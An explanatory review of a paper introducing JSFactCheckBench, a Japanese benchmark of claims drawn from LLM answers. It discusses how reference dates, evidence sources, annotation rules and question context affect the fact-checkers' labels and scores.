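Some labels are right only under conditions that a dataset may not record. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JSFactCheckBench to make these conditions explicit. Its 1,913 claims come from eleven language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that spread on Japanese social media. Three annotators labelled each claim, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim.

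Each label has a reference date, usually the day the researchers collected the evidence. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee is Refuted as of 15 February 2026, and the label would have to change if Japan introduced a fee. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. They labelled each claim for only one date, so the benchmark can't show how many labels would be different a year later.

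When the checkers were told the date, their macro F1 changed by at most 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was statistically significant for three of the six models tested. The effect might be larger on an older benchmark, where a model's knowledge and the labels could be years apart.

The evidence had to come from a list of 1,397 web domains, including sites run by government bodies, universities, newspapers and companies. Niwa and colleagues excluded blogs, PDF files and two fact-checking sites that might have given away the answer. Annotators saw up to ten pages per claim, and almost every claim had at least one page. A NotEnoughInfo label therefore usually means that these pages didn't settle the claim, though other pages from the listed domains or elsewhere might have.

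The rules for combining annotations also affect this label. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two chose NotEnoughInfo, the first annotator's label was used. This makes sense when the other two missed a passage, but it also lets one person's generous reading of a passage decide the label.

A separate rule covers claims that something hasn't happened, such as the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the ten pages mentions such an announcement, the claim counts as Supported. FEVER's annotators would have had to choose NotEnoughInfo, because they needed a sentence that justified a Supported label.

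To validate the labels, two more annotators judged 50 claims using the passages the original annotators had selected. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. This suggests that people interpret the same passage similarly, but the check didn't test whether they would have found the same passage.

The models' scores also differed more when they had to find the relevant passage themselves. The six models had macro F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.77 when given only the passage that decided the label, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when given extracts from all the candidate pages. GPT-5.1 fell only from 0.77 to 0.70, while the weakest open model fell from 0.69 to 0.46. The four open models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might have scored higher.

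### How the question affects a score

JSFactCheckBench labels each claim for whether it is true and for how important it is. Only the importance label depends on the question. For example, a statement about hospital charges is supplementary when someone asks whether calling an ambulance is free, but it would be the main answer if they asked what hospital treatment costs.

Only a quarter of the claims are main claims, which answer their question directly, so a checker's overall accuracy depends mostly on the supplementary ones. All six models were less accurate on main claims, though the difference was significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but scored 67.0% on main claims and 77.0% on supplementary ones. GPT-5.1 scored 74.1% overall and 70.7% on main claims, so a user who cares most about the direct answer would have reason to choose it.

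Showing a checker the question and the full answer can also change its verdict on a claim. Niwa and colleagues told the models to use this context only to work out what the claim meant. One open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims Supported when given the deciding passage without the context. With the context added, it labelled 93% Supported, and its macro F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.37. It seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. Sonnet 5's macro F1 barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75. The full answer can clarify what "he" or "this policy" refers to, but with a weak checker, adding it can do far more harm than leaving the reference unclear.
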